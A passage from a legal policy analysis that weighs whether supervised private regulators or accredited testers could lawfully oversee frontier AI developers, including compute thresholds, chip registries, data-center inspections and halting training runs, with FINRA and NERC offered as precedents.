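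One reply is that the Appointments Clause covers people who hold a continuing position in the government, and FINRA's staff hold none. The foundation can answer that this rewards Congress for moving federal enforcement outside the government. A better reply is that the SEC has the final say. It approves FINRA's rules and can reconsider its disciplinary decisions in full, so a properly appointed official is responsible for both. *Alpine* supports this approach, since the court required SEC review before an expulsion could take effect. But a judge who dissented in part had serious doubts about FINRA's power as a whole.

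Long practice also favors FINRA, because Congress has relied on private regulation of brokers since the 1930s. That argument is weaker after *Slaughter*, where ninety years of practice did not save removal protection. The foundation can also use Roberts's principle that carrying out a law against private parties is executive power. But *Slaughter* concerned officials of a government agency, and extending it to private bodies would disrupt the regulation of securities, futures trading and the power grid.

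If the foundation won, Congress could probably keep a private body's expertise by limiting the body to advice. The supervisor would adopt every rule and decide every case, and the private board would lose its power to refuse. Freedman's testers would be much less exposed because they would only measure, at least as long as their results didn't automatically trigger a legal penalty.

The Cato commentary proposes a compromise in which Congress would charter several private bodies, each supervised by an agency that already knows the subject. A body for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. The private bodies would write standards, test models and audit companies, while the agencies kept the power to compel disclosure, impose penalties and stop a release. Dividing the work would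 make each body less powerful and its legal position easier to defend. But developers might look for the most lenient body, and the president could still dismiss the heads of all the supervising agencies.

### Could either design control compute?

Both plans deal mainly with finished models. Thomas's design deals with compute through the membership threshold, the levy and a rule that cloud companies may not offer closed foreign models that haven't met the standards. His examiners would look at how members train their models, but members would need approval only before deployment, so a developer could finish a dangerous training run without asking anyone's permission.

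The table shows which of the example commission's seven powers Congress could probably assign to a body of each design, including powers that the original proposals leave out.

| Power | Supervised private regulator | Accredited testers |
|---|---|---|
| Setting compute thresholds | Could recommend a number, but the supervisor should decide | Could supply test results |
| Licensing large training runs | Could review applications if the supervisor made the decision | Could check a developer's safety plan |
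| Keeping a chip registry | Could collect the records under rules the supervisor approved | Could check a sample of entries |
| Inspecting data centers | Could inspect members' sites as a condition of membership, and others if a statute allowed it | Only with the owner's consent or under a law that required access |
| Fining firms and halting training | Could impose small penalties, with government review before serious ones took effect | No |
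| Suing in court | No, the supervisor would do it | No |
| Reporting to Congress | Yes | Yes |

The power grid is a better precedent for compute oversight than the securities industry. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, a private body under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, enforces reliability standards for the companies that own and operate the grid. Participation is mandatory, and its system includes audits of physical equipment. Congress could similarly require anyone who operates a large AI data center to register with a private body and admit its inspectors. This would cover cloud companies and chip owners that don't train frontier models and so would not belong to Thomas's organization.

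A private chip registry would raise problems that grid standards mostly don't. It would show how much compute each developer has and where, which its rivals would like to know, so staff on loan from member companies should not see it. It would also attract foreign spies. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every company's models would become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets, and records of where the country's AI chips are would make it more valuable still. The government might then insist on running the registry itself.

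Accredited testers could help with the narrower task of checking compute figures, which developers currently report themselves. A tester with access to billing records and power meters could check whether a training run had stayed below 10^26 operations, but would see only the sites the company disclosed. Finding a hidden data center, or a run split among several owners, requires the power to demand records from companies that have not agreed to an audit.

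Neither kind of private body could safely use its own authority to order a developer to stop a training run. The order would work only if it took effect immediately, but under *Alpine* a private decision that could ruin a company probably has to wait for government review. Congress would have to give the power to stop a run to the supervisor or a court, and a president who wanted the run to continue could tell the supervisor not to act.
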